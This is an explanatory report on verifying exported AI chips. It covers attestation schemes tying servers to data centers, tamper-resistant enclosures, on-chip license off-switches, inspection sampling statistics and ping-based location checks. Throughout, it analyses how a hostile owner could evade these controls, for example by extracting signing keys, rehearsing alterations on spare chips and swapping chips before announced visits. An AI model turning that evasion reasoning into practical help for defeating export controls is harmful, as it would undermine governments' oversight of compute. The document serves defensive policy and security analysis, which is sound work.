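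Rezabek and colleagues, most of them at the blockchain company Flashbots, call their version Data Center Execution Assurance. Ordinary attestation, they observe, certifies what code is running but not where. A dishonest host can exploit this with a "proxy attack": it runs the virtual machine on hardware in its own hands and forwards some of the verifier's questions to an honest machine in a reputable data center. The proposed defense adds a second signature, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records which software started a server. It works in five steps:

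1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers. This amounts to a statement that the server belongs to its data center.
2. When a server starts, its TPM records fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor.
3. A software TPM, which serves the virtual machines on that server, creates a signing key that works only while the fingerprints match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
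4. The confidential virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the same key into its own attestation report, which the Intel processor's attestation system signs.
5. The verifier checks that both reports are fresh, that the certificates are genuine, that the key is the same in both, and that the two sets of software records agree.

A report forwarded from another machine fails the last step because its key won't match. Rezabek and colleagues prove that this binding holds even if the adversary controls all of the host's software, but they assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. They also describe a simpler setting in which the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the software TPM itself. The result there depends more directly on the provider's honesty.

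The delay is short, at roughly 0.6 seconds in total according to Rezabek and colleagues. Over 500 runs, a signed report took about 0.55 seconds from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a software one. Intel's attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud, and comparing the records took about 0.2. Attestation on the researchers' own server took about 1.1 seconds. With a physical TPM as well, the total would be nearly 2 seconds, which is still acceptable for a check that a customer makes once per session. Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the large cloud companies they surveyed, only Google offered the hardware for both settings, and AMD's processors lacked a type of software record that the scheme needs.

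### Proving whose machine it is

TEE Anchor, by Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, does without the TPM. It relies on the unique identity number, or Chip ID, built into every processor with a major TEE. To register a machine, the organization that manages it reads the Chip ID from data signed by the processor's maker, then issues and publishes its own certificate for that number. If the organization later sells or retires the machine, it adds the certificate to a public revocation list.

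The verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then checks the organization's certificate and compares the Chip ID in it with the one in the verified report. A match means that the report came from one of the organization's machines. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a server at home can't use it to impersonate a server at a bank, because the processor's maker has tied the key to the Chip ID of the machine it came from.

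In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for Intel's TDX and 5.5 for SGX, and registering a machine took about 6 to 7. Sakurai contrasts this with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that a TPM needs. Leaving out the TPM does save that time, but the comparison makes TEE Anchor look somewhat faster than it is. TEE Anchor's figures cover only the checking, and every verifier also has to wait for the processor to produce and send a report. TEE Anchor also provides less information about the server, since it doesn't check which hypervisor is running.

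Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in nearly the same way. The owner collects an identity number from each machine and signs a certificate that contains it, and the verifier looks for the same number in Intel's certificate for the machine. Intel includes the feature in its attestation software, but it covers only Intel's TEEs. Rezabek and colleagues see it as a complement to their scheme, because it establishes who owns the hardware, while theirs establishes the state of the host's software.

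| Scheme | What it binds together | Who issues the certificate | Which processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A virtual machine's attestation, the server's TPM and the host's software | The cloud provider | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| TEE Anchor | A processor's Chip ID and an organization | The organization that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | A machine's identity number and its owner | The owner | Intel only |

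### When the operator wants the protection to fail

In all three schemes, the party that issues the certificate normally has custody of the machine. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Sakurai excludes from the threat model attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out.

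Rezabek and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a cloud provider that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue (L) than it could gain (G). That is plausible for a company like Google, whose customers would leave if it stole their data. With export limits, though, the victim of the cheating is a foreign government, and the customers may benefit. A provider that quietly helped tenants get around a limit might attract business, and an AI company that trains its own models has no cloud customers to lose. Both operators could gain from cheating, though fear of losing their chip supply may still restrain them.

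Suppose such an operator registers its servers under TEE Anchor. It issues truthful certificates, since the machines are its own. Its staff then extract the signing key from one of them and use it to sign a false report. The report carries the Chip ID of a registered machine and every certificate in the chain is genuine, so the verifier finds a match and accepts it. The operator could revoke the machine's certificate, but it is also the one carrying out the attack.

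Data Center Execution Assurance doesn't solve this either. An operator that starts its server with approved software in the declared building will pass all five steps even with an interposer on the memory. Rezabek and colleagues note that if the TPM binding fails, the verifier still has the TEE's ordinary guarantees. Those guarantees don't cover this attack.

The schemes also certify something slightly different from what an exporter wants to know. If someone moves a server to another country, its processor's certificate stays valid until the organization revokes it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that someone clears the sensitive keys when hardware leaves the protected site, but a smuggler has no reason to do so. The certificates also cover the server's processor or its TPM, while the export license covers the AI chips, which the owner can move to a different server. An exporter could add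 the AI chips' own identity keys to the list, but would also need to check the chips' location.

These proofs are still useful when the operator is honest and the attacker is someone else. They make it hard for a diverted server in an unknown building to pass for one that belongs to a vetted cloud company. This helps a verifier in the first two custody arrangements, where the chips are on the exporter's own soil or with a trusted foreign operator. If the operator is untrusted, the certificate has to come from another party.

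TEE Anchor lets any organization issue the certificates, so an exporting government could record the Chip IDs before the servers ship and sign the certificates itself. The operator then couldn't register undeclared machines, and the government could revoke a machine's certificate without asking anyone. But the government would be certifying the physical security of a building it doesn't control.

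The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, comes closer to solving that problem. According to Sakurai, its members jointly keep a public register of which processor is at which location, and they must approve each new entry by majority vote. The evidence for an entry can include a visit to the machine by members, or radio tags that show signs of tampering. Sakurai regards these measures as costly compared with TEE Anchor. They give an exporter evidence from someone other than the operator, though a single visit can't show what happens to the machine afterward. Rezabek and colleagues similarly suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the cloud if they had tamper-evident enclosures and kept records of intrusions. Standard servers would need that extra hardware, and someone other than the owner would have to check it.

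## What can an owner do that a thief or a tenant cannot?

A thief has one or a few chips to work on. A tenant may use thousands, but only through software. An owner has thousands of chips in a private building and also controls the electricity, the network and the staff.

Anderson (2020) observes in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, that some companies have business models that make their customers the enemy. Like console makers, a printer maker that wants to block other firms' ink must defend its device against customers, who may even have a legal right to tamper with it.

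### What lawful possession adds

An owner can keep working on an attack for as long as the chip is worth unlocking, while a thief has to worry about the police and a tenant's contract runs out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a generation of AI chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, so an attack that takes a year to develop could still be worthwhile.

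An owner also controls the electricity and the network. It can cut the power to a chip, which disables any alarm that has no battery. It can disconnect the chip from the network to stop it from sending reports, or keep it in a shielded room where shutdown commands cannot reach it.

Repair staff have the best excuse for opening a machine. Banks protect customers' PINs with hardware security modules, which are small computers in cases that respond to tampering. Anderson describes the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent for these devices. The bank can send a guard to watch the engineer, but a guard on the minimum wage probably can't tell a repair from an attack. The bank at least wants the guard to stop an attack, whereas when the owner is the attacker, the guard and the engineer both work for the owner.

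Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted people, because each extra person might become a whistleblower. They note that larger conspiracies do happen, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists in secret, or thousands if it no longer cared who knew.

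An owner also controls much of what outsiders see. It can report a chip as lost, or say a server is open for repair. Such explanations are believable because AI hardware fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. An inspector who found a technician working on an open server at such a site would have little reason to be suspicious.

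### Practicing on 1 percent of the stock

An owner with 10,000 chips could ruin 100 of them while developing an attack and still have 9,900 to use it on. A tenant who rents all 10,000 can't open any of them, so it has none to practice on. A thief who steals one eight-chip server can practice on those chips, but will have at most seven left to unlock after the first failure.

The owner can make more attempts than the thief, and so is much more likely to find a method that works. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing one, the owner would have about an 87 percent chance of finding one in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the thief would have about a 15 percent chance in eight. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, but that favors whoever can make more of them.

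The owner may be able to practice on faulty chips without ruining any working ones. A US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would have 45 faulty ones a year, and if it kept them instead of returning them, it would have 100 to practice on in a little over two years. Some would be too damaged to be useful, but many faults leave most of the chip intact.

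Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips uses 100 of them to practice an attack. Those chips are only part of the cost. Attacking *n* chips costs roughly F + *n* × m, where F is the cost of developing the method and m is the cost of applying it to each further chip. An owner with many chips can spread F across them. Whether it is worth attacking the other 9,900 depends mainly on m, which Rohlf thinks a lasting mechanism must keep high.

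### Ansari's three tiers

The cost per chip is central to Ansari's case for accepting imperfect protection. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as all-or-nothing, and asks what each type of attacker could realistically do.

| Attacker | Realistic means | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm avoiding license costs or reporting duties | Mostly software: altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the license check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
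| Well-funded non-state group in a permissive country | Selected physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Nation-state | Specialized laboratories that can open and alter chips; interference before delivery | Leave evidence that someone can find later |

Existing techniques, such as firmware that must be signed by the manufacturer, can in principle protect against a commercial firm. A state's laboratory can probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. The supply chain is the exception, because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging can spread to a whole production run with no further work on each chip.

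Ansari concludes from this that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, rather than perfect resistance to it. A state that attacks its own chips should leave traces that inspectors can later find by examining the chip, cutting it open or noticing a discrepancy in a register. Two years earlier, CNAS took a similar view of chips that inspectors can occasionally visit.

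The tiers are less separate than they appear in the table. A comparable IBM scheme from 1991 divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. Anderson calls it dated because outsiders now rent the equipment that only funded organizations once had. Commercial laboratories that take chips apart are also a growing business, particularly in China. A company in Ansari's first tier that owns 10,000 chips could therefore hire some of the third tier's abilities.

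The claim that physical attacks don't scale is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne think that a state openly breaching its commitments might put thousands of experts to work, then set up a routine process for disabling the protection on many chips. They say its feasibility would depend on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money needed per chip. Suppose a laboratory has 50 workstations. If each can alter one chip a day, the owner's remaining 9,900 chips take 198 days. If each chip takes 30 days, they take more than 16 years, by which time the chips are obsolete. Petrie and Aarne find the cost per device hard to estimate even for the best existing enclosures, so it isn't clear which case is more realistic.

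An owner can also escape the chip-by-chip work if a secret taken from one chip works for others, as a stolen attestation key might.

### When the owner controls the evidence

A standard based on evidence requires someone other than the attacker to see the traces of tampering. In a data center, the owner keeps the repair records and camera footage and can falsify both. Marks on the chip are better evidence because they are harder to remove, but the owner can keep a marked chip away from the inspector.

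This works only on a small scale. According to Petrie and Aarne, a company facing random inspections would have to choose tampering that is hard to detect, or limit it to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. An operator with 10,000 chips might be able to explain the loss of 20, but not of 5,000. Ansari's standard therefore still holds against an owner who has to mark thousands of chips, provided the verifier has its own list of serial numbers and treats a missing chip as a possible violation.

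The standard is much weaker against the practice stage, which needs only 100 chips, few enough to pass for ordinary failures. A rule that every failed chip must go to the verifier would help. Without one, the owner can rehearse both the attack and its concealment on spare chips, opening and resealing them until its own experts can't find the marks, before starting on the rest. A thief rarely gets to practice like this. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear monitoring, though they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data center's chips without detection.

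One response is to make every enclosure different, so that breaking into one helps less with the next. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a physical unclonable function in its wall. The chip derives a secret key from the wall's exact electrical properties. Damaging the wall changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce the key it needs to sign reports. Each chip could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one stops. In both cases the verifier learns of a problem without first entering the building. The owner can still blame a power cut or a broken cable, but it needs an explanation each time a chip stops reporting.

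### How far today's chips have come

The AI chips that data centers now use have none of this protection. Ansari quotes a January 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute, which examined the security features on Nvidia's H100 GPU. RAND found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". They make circumvention gradually more expensive but don't rule it out. RAND called for more research into whether governance mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's possession.

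Nvidia has since added encryption between chips that work together. This protects data on its way in and out of a chip, but it doesn't stop an owner from altering the chip's circuits. The interposer attacks of 2025 showed that an owner may not even need to open the chip.

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop of hardware and policy specialists, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Gabriel Kulp, the lead author of the RAND report, was also one of this paper's lead authors.

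Buyers have begun to ask for AI chips that can prove their identity and configuration with keys in their own hardware, without relying on the host machine. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May, calls for such chips in facilities that guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They would remove the dependence on the server's processor that the 2025 attacks exploited. But the operator of such a facility presumably wants its weights to stay secret and has no reason to sabotage the chips. RAND's finding appears to hold for an owner who has a reason to sabotage them.

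### FlexHEG: a sealed enclosure with a second processor

FlexHEG's sealed enclosure and guarantee processor are designed on the assumption that the owner may be hostile. In the version Petrie and Aarne favor, the guarantee processor is an "interlock" that data and instructions pass through on their way into and out of the AI chip. The verifier then needs to trust only this smaller processor, whose design would be public, and can treat the AI chip as a black box.

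The interlock encrypts all data leaving the enclosure and controls which other chips receive the key. It can therefore count the chips working together, a number the verifier needs when the limit applies to a large training run. To check what the chips are doing, the guarantee processor would receive a declaration of each operation, read parts of the chip's memory and recompute a random sample of the results. It could then sign a statement that a model took less than a given amount of computing to train, without revealing the model. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip at a time.

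They estimate how much computing power the encryption would need, using the H100's figures. The chip's fast link to neighboring chips carries 900 billion bytes a second. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of that would take 6.75 × 10¹³ operations a second, equivalent to about 3 percent of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ the chip can perform. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent, which is a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

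The enclosure is meant to protect against the owner's physical access. In one version, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes the readings, which triggers a mechanism that wipes secrets and blows fuses. A battery keeps the sensors running because the owner controls the power supply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

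The enclosure's required strength depends on what the owner promises. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient if the owner only has to show how it has used its chips. If the owner makes a promise about future use, the enclosure must also be able to disable the chip. Otherwise the owner could keep its promise until it had what it wanted and then remove the guarantee processor.

Heat and repairs make the enclosure harder to build than a bank's security module. A single Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through its walls or be thin enough to fit between the chip and its cooling plate. A box around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but an attacker who opened it would reach every chip inside. It would also contain more parts that could fail, and opening it for repairs would give the owner the access the box is meant to prevent.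 Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips and leaving the box shut.

False alarms would also be expensive, because an AI chip with blown fuses is permanently unusable, whereas a bank can reload the keys that its security module erases. Anderson notes that a module that destroys itself when frozen can't reliably travel by ordinary freight, because an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C. Some modules that Anderson's group bought online didn't work when they arrived.

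The best existing enclosures offer some encouragement. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from two companies, IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's standard for such modules, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. An older IBM module, the 4758, had the same rating for its hardware. Anderson and several students tried to break it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But most customers ran banking software on it that the rating did not cover, and flaws in that software let a programmer extract PINs and keys. A flexHEG device would have the same weakness if its rules contained a mistake, even if its enclosure were strong.

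Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, and they aim to make doing so too expensive to be worthwhile in most cases. Their design assumes an honest supply chain. If a state that will later be subject to the limits helps to design the device, it could introduce a subtle weakness for its own use.

A prototype exists for only part of the system. The prototype Petrie and Aarne mention measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail, which could help to identify what the chip is doing, but it doesn't test whether an enclosure can keep an owner out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports flexHEGs, still described them as "conceptual hardware modules" two months after Petrie and Aarne's report.

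Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They put the cost of a full development program outside the chip companies at $10 million to $100 million, so the roughly $4 million that two funders gave in 2024 was less than half the minimum. Building the device into the chips would take longer. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. No flexHEG projects were active at the last report, so 2027 looks out of reach. The proposal's first part expresses confidence that some variant is feasible, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

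### Off-switches across the chip

James Petrie, who co-wrote both flexHEG reports, later wrote *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, whose scattered security blocks don't need a sealed box. The function that each block controls can be as simple as sending data left or right at a junction. The licensing works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its function switched off.
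2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes on to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its wiring. If the license is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block switches its function off until the next license arrives.

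Under this design, some of the owner's advantages work against the owner. Cutting the power resets the allowance to zero, and cutting the network stops new licenses from arriving. Keeping a shutdown command from reaching the chip achieves nothing, because the chip stops by default. The owner also cannot save an old license and reuse it, because a new 128-bit random number would have to match an earlier one. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the probability of a match is about 10⁻²⁵.

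The largest part of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, so a block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use an estimated 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Ansari thinks this budget leaves too little room for the extra circuitry that smartcards and payment terminals need to avoid leaking information and to detect interference. The objection seems fair, since Petrie recommends some of the same protections without including them in the estimate. But it isn't necessarily fatal, because even if each block had to be five times as large, 10,000 of them would take only 2.5 percent of the transistors, though that would exceed Petrie's figure of under 1 percent.

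The blocks also have to be in the right places. If the owner could rearrange its workload to use only circuits that no block controls, it wouldn't have to attack the blocks, so Petrie wants auditors to check the chip's layout. Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

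Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend, or $100,000 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips. A state that openly attacks chips in its possession is the "ambitious" case, and the one that most concerns an exporter selling to a hostile country. Petrie mixes block designs partly as a precaution against such a state, which may have unexpected abilities. One type of block uses no cryptography, only secret bits that the authorizer also knows. After five years of licenses had revealed half of those bits, an attacker would need about a year of guessing to forge a license. An owner might have that year, but would still have to defeat the other types of block.

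Petrie reports no prototype and acknowledges several practical obstacles. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and thousands of extra blocks could complicate the layout. A fault in a block could stop a customer's legitimate work. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centers off the internet for security.

Ansari points out that flexHEG concentrates its defenses in one enclosure, which makes them easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure. The off-switches have no single point of failure, but nothing shields them from an owner with laboratory equipment. A manufacturer could combine the two designs, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible additions.

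An off-switch also can't detect what a licensed chip is doing. An operator that lies about its customers would still receive its licenses unless the authorizer had other evidence. FlexHEG could check some properties of the work, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that the device can't detect how people use the results.

Neither design helps much with chips already abroad. The off-switches have to be built in at the factory. A flexHEG enclosure could in principle go around an existing chip, but the owner would have to let someone install it, and would have had unsupervised access to the chip until then.

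## How likely is an inspection to find missing or altered chips?

AI chips already abroad have no sealed enclosure or off-switch, so an exporter usually has to send an inspector to find out what has happened to them. The inspector may want to check that the declared chips are present, that nobody has altered them, and that the operator uses them as agreed. A visit works well for checking presence but much less well for checking alteration or use.

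To check that the chips are present, an inspector counts the servers, reads their serial numbers and compares them with a list. Even without the list, a rough estimate of how many chips are there helps. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a facility is too small to hold the chips shipped to it, the inspector has probably found a violation.

An altered chip is harder to find than a missing one because it can sit in its slot, carry the right serial number and run normally. The inspector has to examine the chip itself with a method that can reveal that particular alteration, and today's AI chips have no tamper-evident packaging. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods for verifying the chips' location, users and uses. None is mainly a test for alteration, although evidence of tampering on a returned chip would prompt an investigation.

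A server training a forbidden model looks much the same from the aisle as one answering customers' questions. The evidence is in the operator's records, so Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has assigned to each customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a physical cross-check on the jobs an operator declares. Separate, secured chips would check whether the declarations are accurate, for example by rerunning the jobs, and whether the jobs add up to the total computing estimated from power meters and other sensors. Suppose 10,000 chips run at full load for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared jobs account for 5 million. The operator would then have to explain the other 2.2 million. Existing data centers could install the sensors, but the method still has unsolved technical problems.

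Inspectors searching for altered chips also need to know that few chips are missing, because an owner could keep the altered ones in another building and pass every inspection of the first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore combines inspections for tampering with inspections for diversion.

### How many chips to examine

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every chip, so they take a sample. Let *f* be the share of chips that are bad, meaning missing or altered, and let *q* be the chance that the inspector recognizes a bad chip when it comes up. Each chip drawn at random exposes the cheating with probability *fq*. If the inspector draws *n* chips, the chance of at least one detection is about

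1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and practices an attack on 100 of them, so *f* is 1 percent. An inspector then asks to see 300 serial numbers. If the 100 chips are gone and the owner can't produce substitutes, *q* is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the chips are back in their slots and the owner has hidden the alterations so well that the inspector would recognize only one in ten, *q* is 0.1 and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

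| What is wrong at the site | *f* | *q* | Chance of detection with 300 chips | Chips needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips are missing | 10% | 1 | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| A tenth are altered and well hidden | 10% | 0.1 | 95% | About 300 |
| One in a hundred is missing | 1% | 1 | 95% | About 300 |
| One in a hundred is altered and well hidden | 1% | 0.1 | 26% | About 3,000 |
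| One in a thousand is missing | 0.1% | 1 | 26% | About 3,000 |

The size of the site hardly matters, because the formula depends on the share of chips that are missing or altered. If 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing, 29 random checks would probably find at least one missing chip. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting diversion on the scale needed to train a large model, but it is likely to miss an owner who has altered only a few chips to practice an attack.

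At five minutes a chip, one inspector needs 25 hours to check 300 chips and 250 hours to check 3,000. Inspectors could instead examine fewer chips more carefully, since the chance of detection depends mostly on *n* multiplied by *q*. If a laboratory could recognize nine altered chips in ten, sending it 30 chips would give a 24 percent chance of detection, nearly the same as quick checks of 300 chips at *q* = 0.1. If the altered chips stay in place, ten visits with a 26 percent chance each give about a 95 percent chance of detection overall.

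That calculation assumes that each examination has an independent chance of detecting an alteration. But a hidden alteration may fool the inspector's method every time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the method can reveal the alteration, the chance of detection can't exceed 10 percent, even if the inspector examines all 10,000 chips ten times. An owner who rehearses the concealment on spare chips would aim for an alteration that the method always misses.

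The formula also assumes that the inspector spreads the sample around the building. Chips usually leave a site in whole servers, typically eight at a time, so 100 missing chips may mean 13 missing servers out of 1,250. An inspector who checks one chip in each of 300 servers still has at least a 95 percent chance of finding a server missing. If the inspector saves time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, the chance falls to about 33 percent, even though the sample is slightly larger, at 304 chips.

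### What an owner can do with advance notice

An owner that knows the date of a visit can reduce *f* for the day. It can fill the gaps with servers borrowed from another of its sites, and if it has changed only the firmware, it can reload the original. Physical alterations are harder to undo, but the owner can swap the altered chips for clean spares and list the altered ones as awaiting repair. If no bad chips are in the building, *f* and the chance of detection are both zero, whatever the sample size.

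An owner who has lent chips to a forbidden customer nearby may lose little by bringing them back for each announced inspection. Returning them for two days every three months would take up about 2 percent of their working time, and the owner would also have to transport them. Unannounced visits prevent this only if the owner doesn't learn of them in advance. If someone in the host state's government warned the owner before half of the visits, an average chance of 95 percent of finding that chips were missing would fall to about 48 percent.

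Letting the owner choose the sample is just as damaging. An owner with 9,900 good chips can fill a sample of 300 without including a bad one. The verifier has to draw serial numbers at random from a list that the owner did not write, because the owner could leave the altered chips off its own inventory.

Such a list is hard to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS gets quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but that these record what companies have shipped over time, and that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centers in the agency's scheme for vetted foreign operators have to keep such logs, and they report twice a year. Chips may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and one of many small resellers before reaching a data center. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could trace every chip through that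 chain.

Even with a good list, an inspector who waits in an office while staff fetch the chips may receive dummies with forged labels, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Going to the rack is safer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip authenticate itself with its secret key. The key check detects a dummy, but not an altered chip that still has its key.

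Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to have randomly chosen chips shipped to an embassy removes some of these problems. The owner must use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from a forbidden location. The verifier also receives the chip, so a laboratory could examine it without the owner's staff in the room. But they expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the chips an owner already replaces, which is about 45 a year for an owner of 10,000. That might mean ten requests a year. Ten random requests have a 65 percent chance of exposing an owner who has diverted a tenth of its chips, but only about a 10 percent chance if it has diverted one in a hundred. Requesting 300 chips would raise the latter chance to about 95 percent, but that is nearly seven times the number normally replaced in a year.

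### What regular visits would cost

Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that importers hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and supervise. The auditors would visit data centers at random, check the number of servers and inspect a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if the auditors visit larger sites more often.

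A simple case shows roughly where such a figure can come from. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites, and auditors make 420 visits in six months, picking a site at random each time. Each site gets a visit every two months on average, but the chance that auditors never visit a particular site in those six months is (139/140)⁴²⁰, or about 5 percent. The calculation works only if an auditor who visits a site with a missing chip notices that it is gone.

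Aarne and Grunewald estimate that inspections would cost at most about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the purchase price. At 840 visits a year, that is about $3,000 a visit, which might pay for an auditor to travel to a data center and count servers but leaves little for examining chips in a laboratory. 840 visits is also a lot compared with the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes each year for all the goods it controls. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

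### CSET's comparison of visits and timing checks

In 2026 Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to verify where exported chips are. The study sorts the methods into five types: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published that October.

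The team judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria at the time. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about mailing chips in. The disagreement may be about whether embassy staff can tell a genuine chip from a replica or from another chip with a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn about both tricks.

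The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. Such a one-sided result is surprising because Aarne and Grunewald estimate that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year for a million chips. That equals the low end of the cost range for the server network that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

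Frequency probably explains part of the difference. A server network can check every connected chip many times a day, while the auditors in the example above visit each site every two months. The cost of visits also grows with the number of sites, whereas the same servers can check more chips at little extra cost. At five million chips, the visits Aarne and Grunewald describe would cost $12.5 million a year, as much as the most expensive network, and they would cost more if a visit to a foreign data center costs much more than $3,000.

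Because the team counted diverted chips, the ranking is of little use for judging an owner who keeps every chip at the declared address and alters some of them. An owner who can fake the timing check could also change the ranking. Suppose timing checks find 90 percent of diverted chips for $5 million a year, and visits find 50 percent for $20 million. Timing checks then find 18 percent of diverted chips per million dollars, against 2.5 percent for visits. They would lose their lead only if the owner could hide about 86 percent of the chips they would otherwise have found. An owner probably couldn't hide that many with a trick that takes a month of laboratory work per chip, but might with one that works on every chip at once.

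CSET recommends supplementing timing checks with a small number of physical inspections. This could work well because the timing checks narrow down which chips to inspect. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips are in the wrong place and don't respond to the trusted servers, and that another 1,000 don't respond because of faults or network trouble. An inspector who picks at random from all 100,000 chips needs to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing one. An inspector who picks only from the 2,000 unresponsive chips needs to check five, because half of those 2,000 are missing (1 − 0.5⁵ is about 97 percent). Altered chips that respond normally aren't in that group, so the inspector still has to sample at random from all the chips to find them.

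### What a timing check can and cannot show

In a timing check, a server measures how long a chip takes to send back a reply signed with the chip's secret key. These checks work best over long distances. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometers from Shenzhen, so even at the speed of light, a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in China.

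The verifier can also combine distances from several servers to estimate a position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies difficulties both in converting delays into distances and in combining those distances. Signals in optical cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. The chip also needs time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond of unexplained delay makes the chip look as much as 100 kilometers farther away over cable.

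CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An owner could therefore move a chip across town to an undeclared building without changing the result. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia rented by someone in China would pass. An altered chip that still has its key will respond as quickly as an untouched one.

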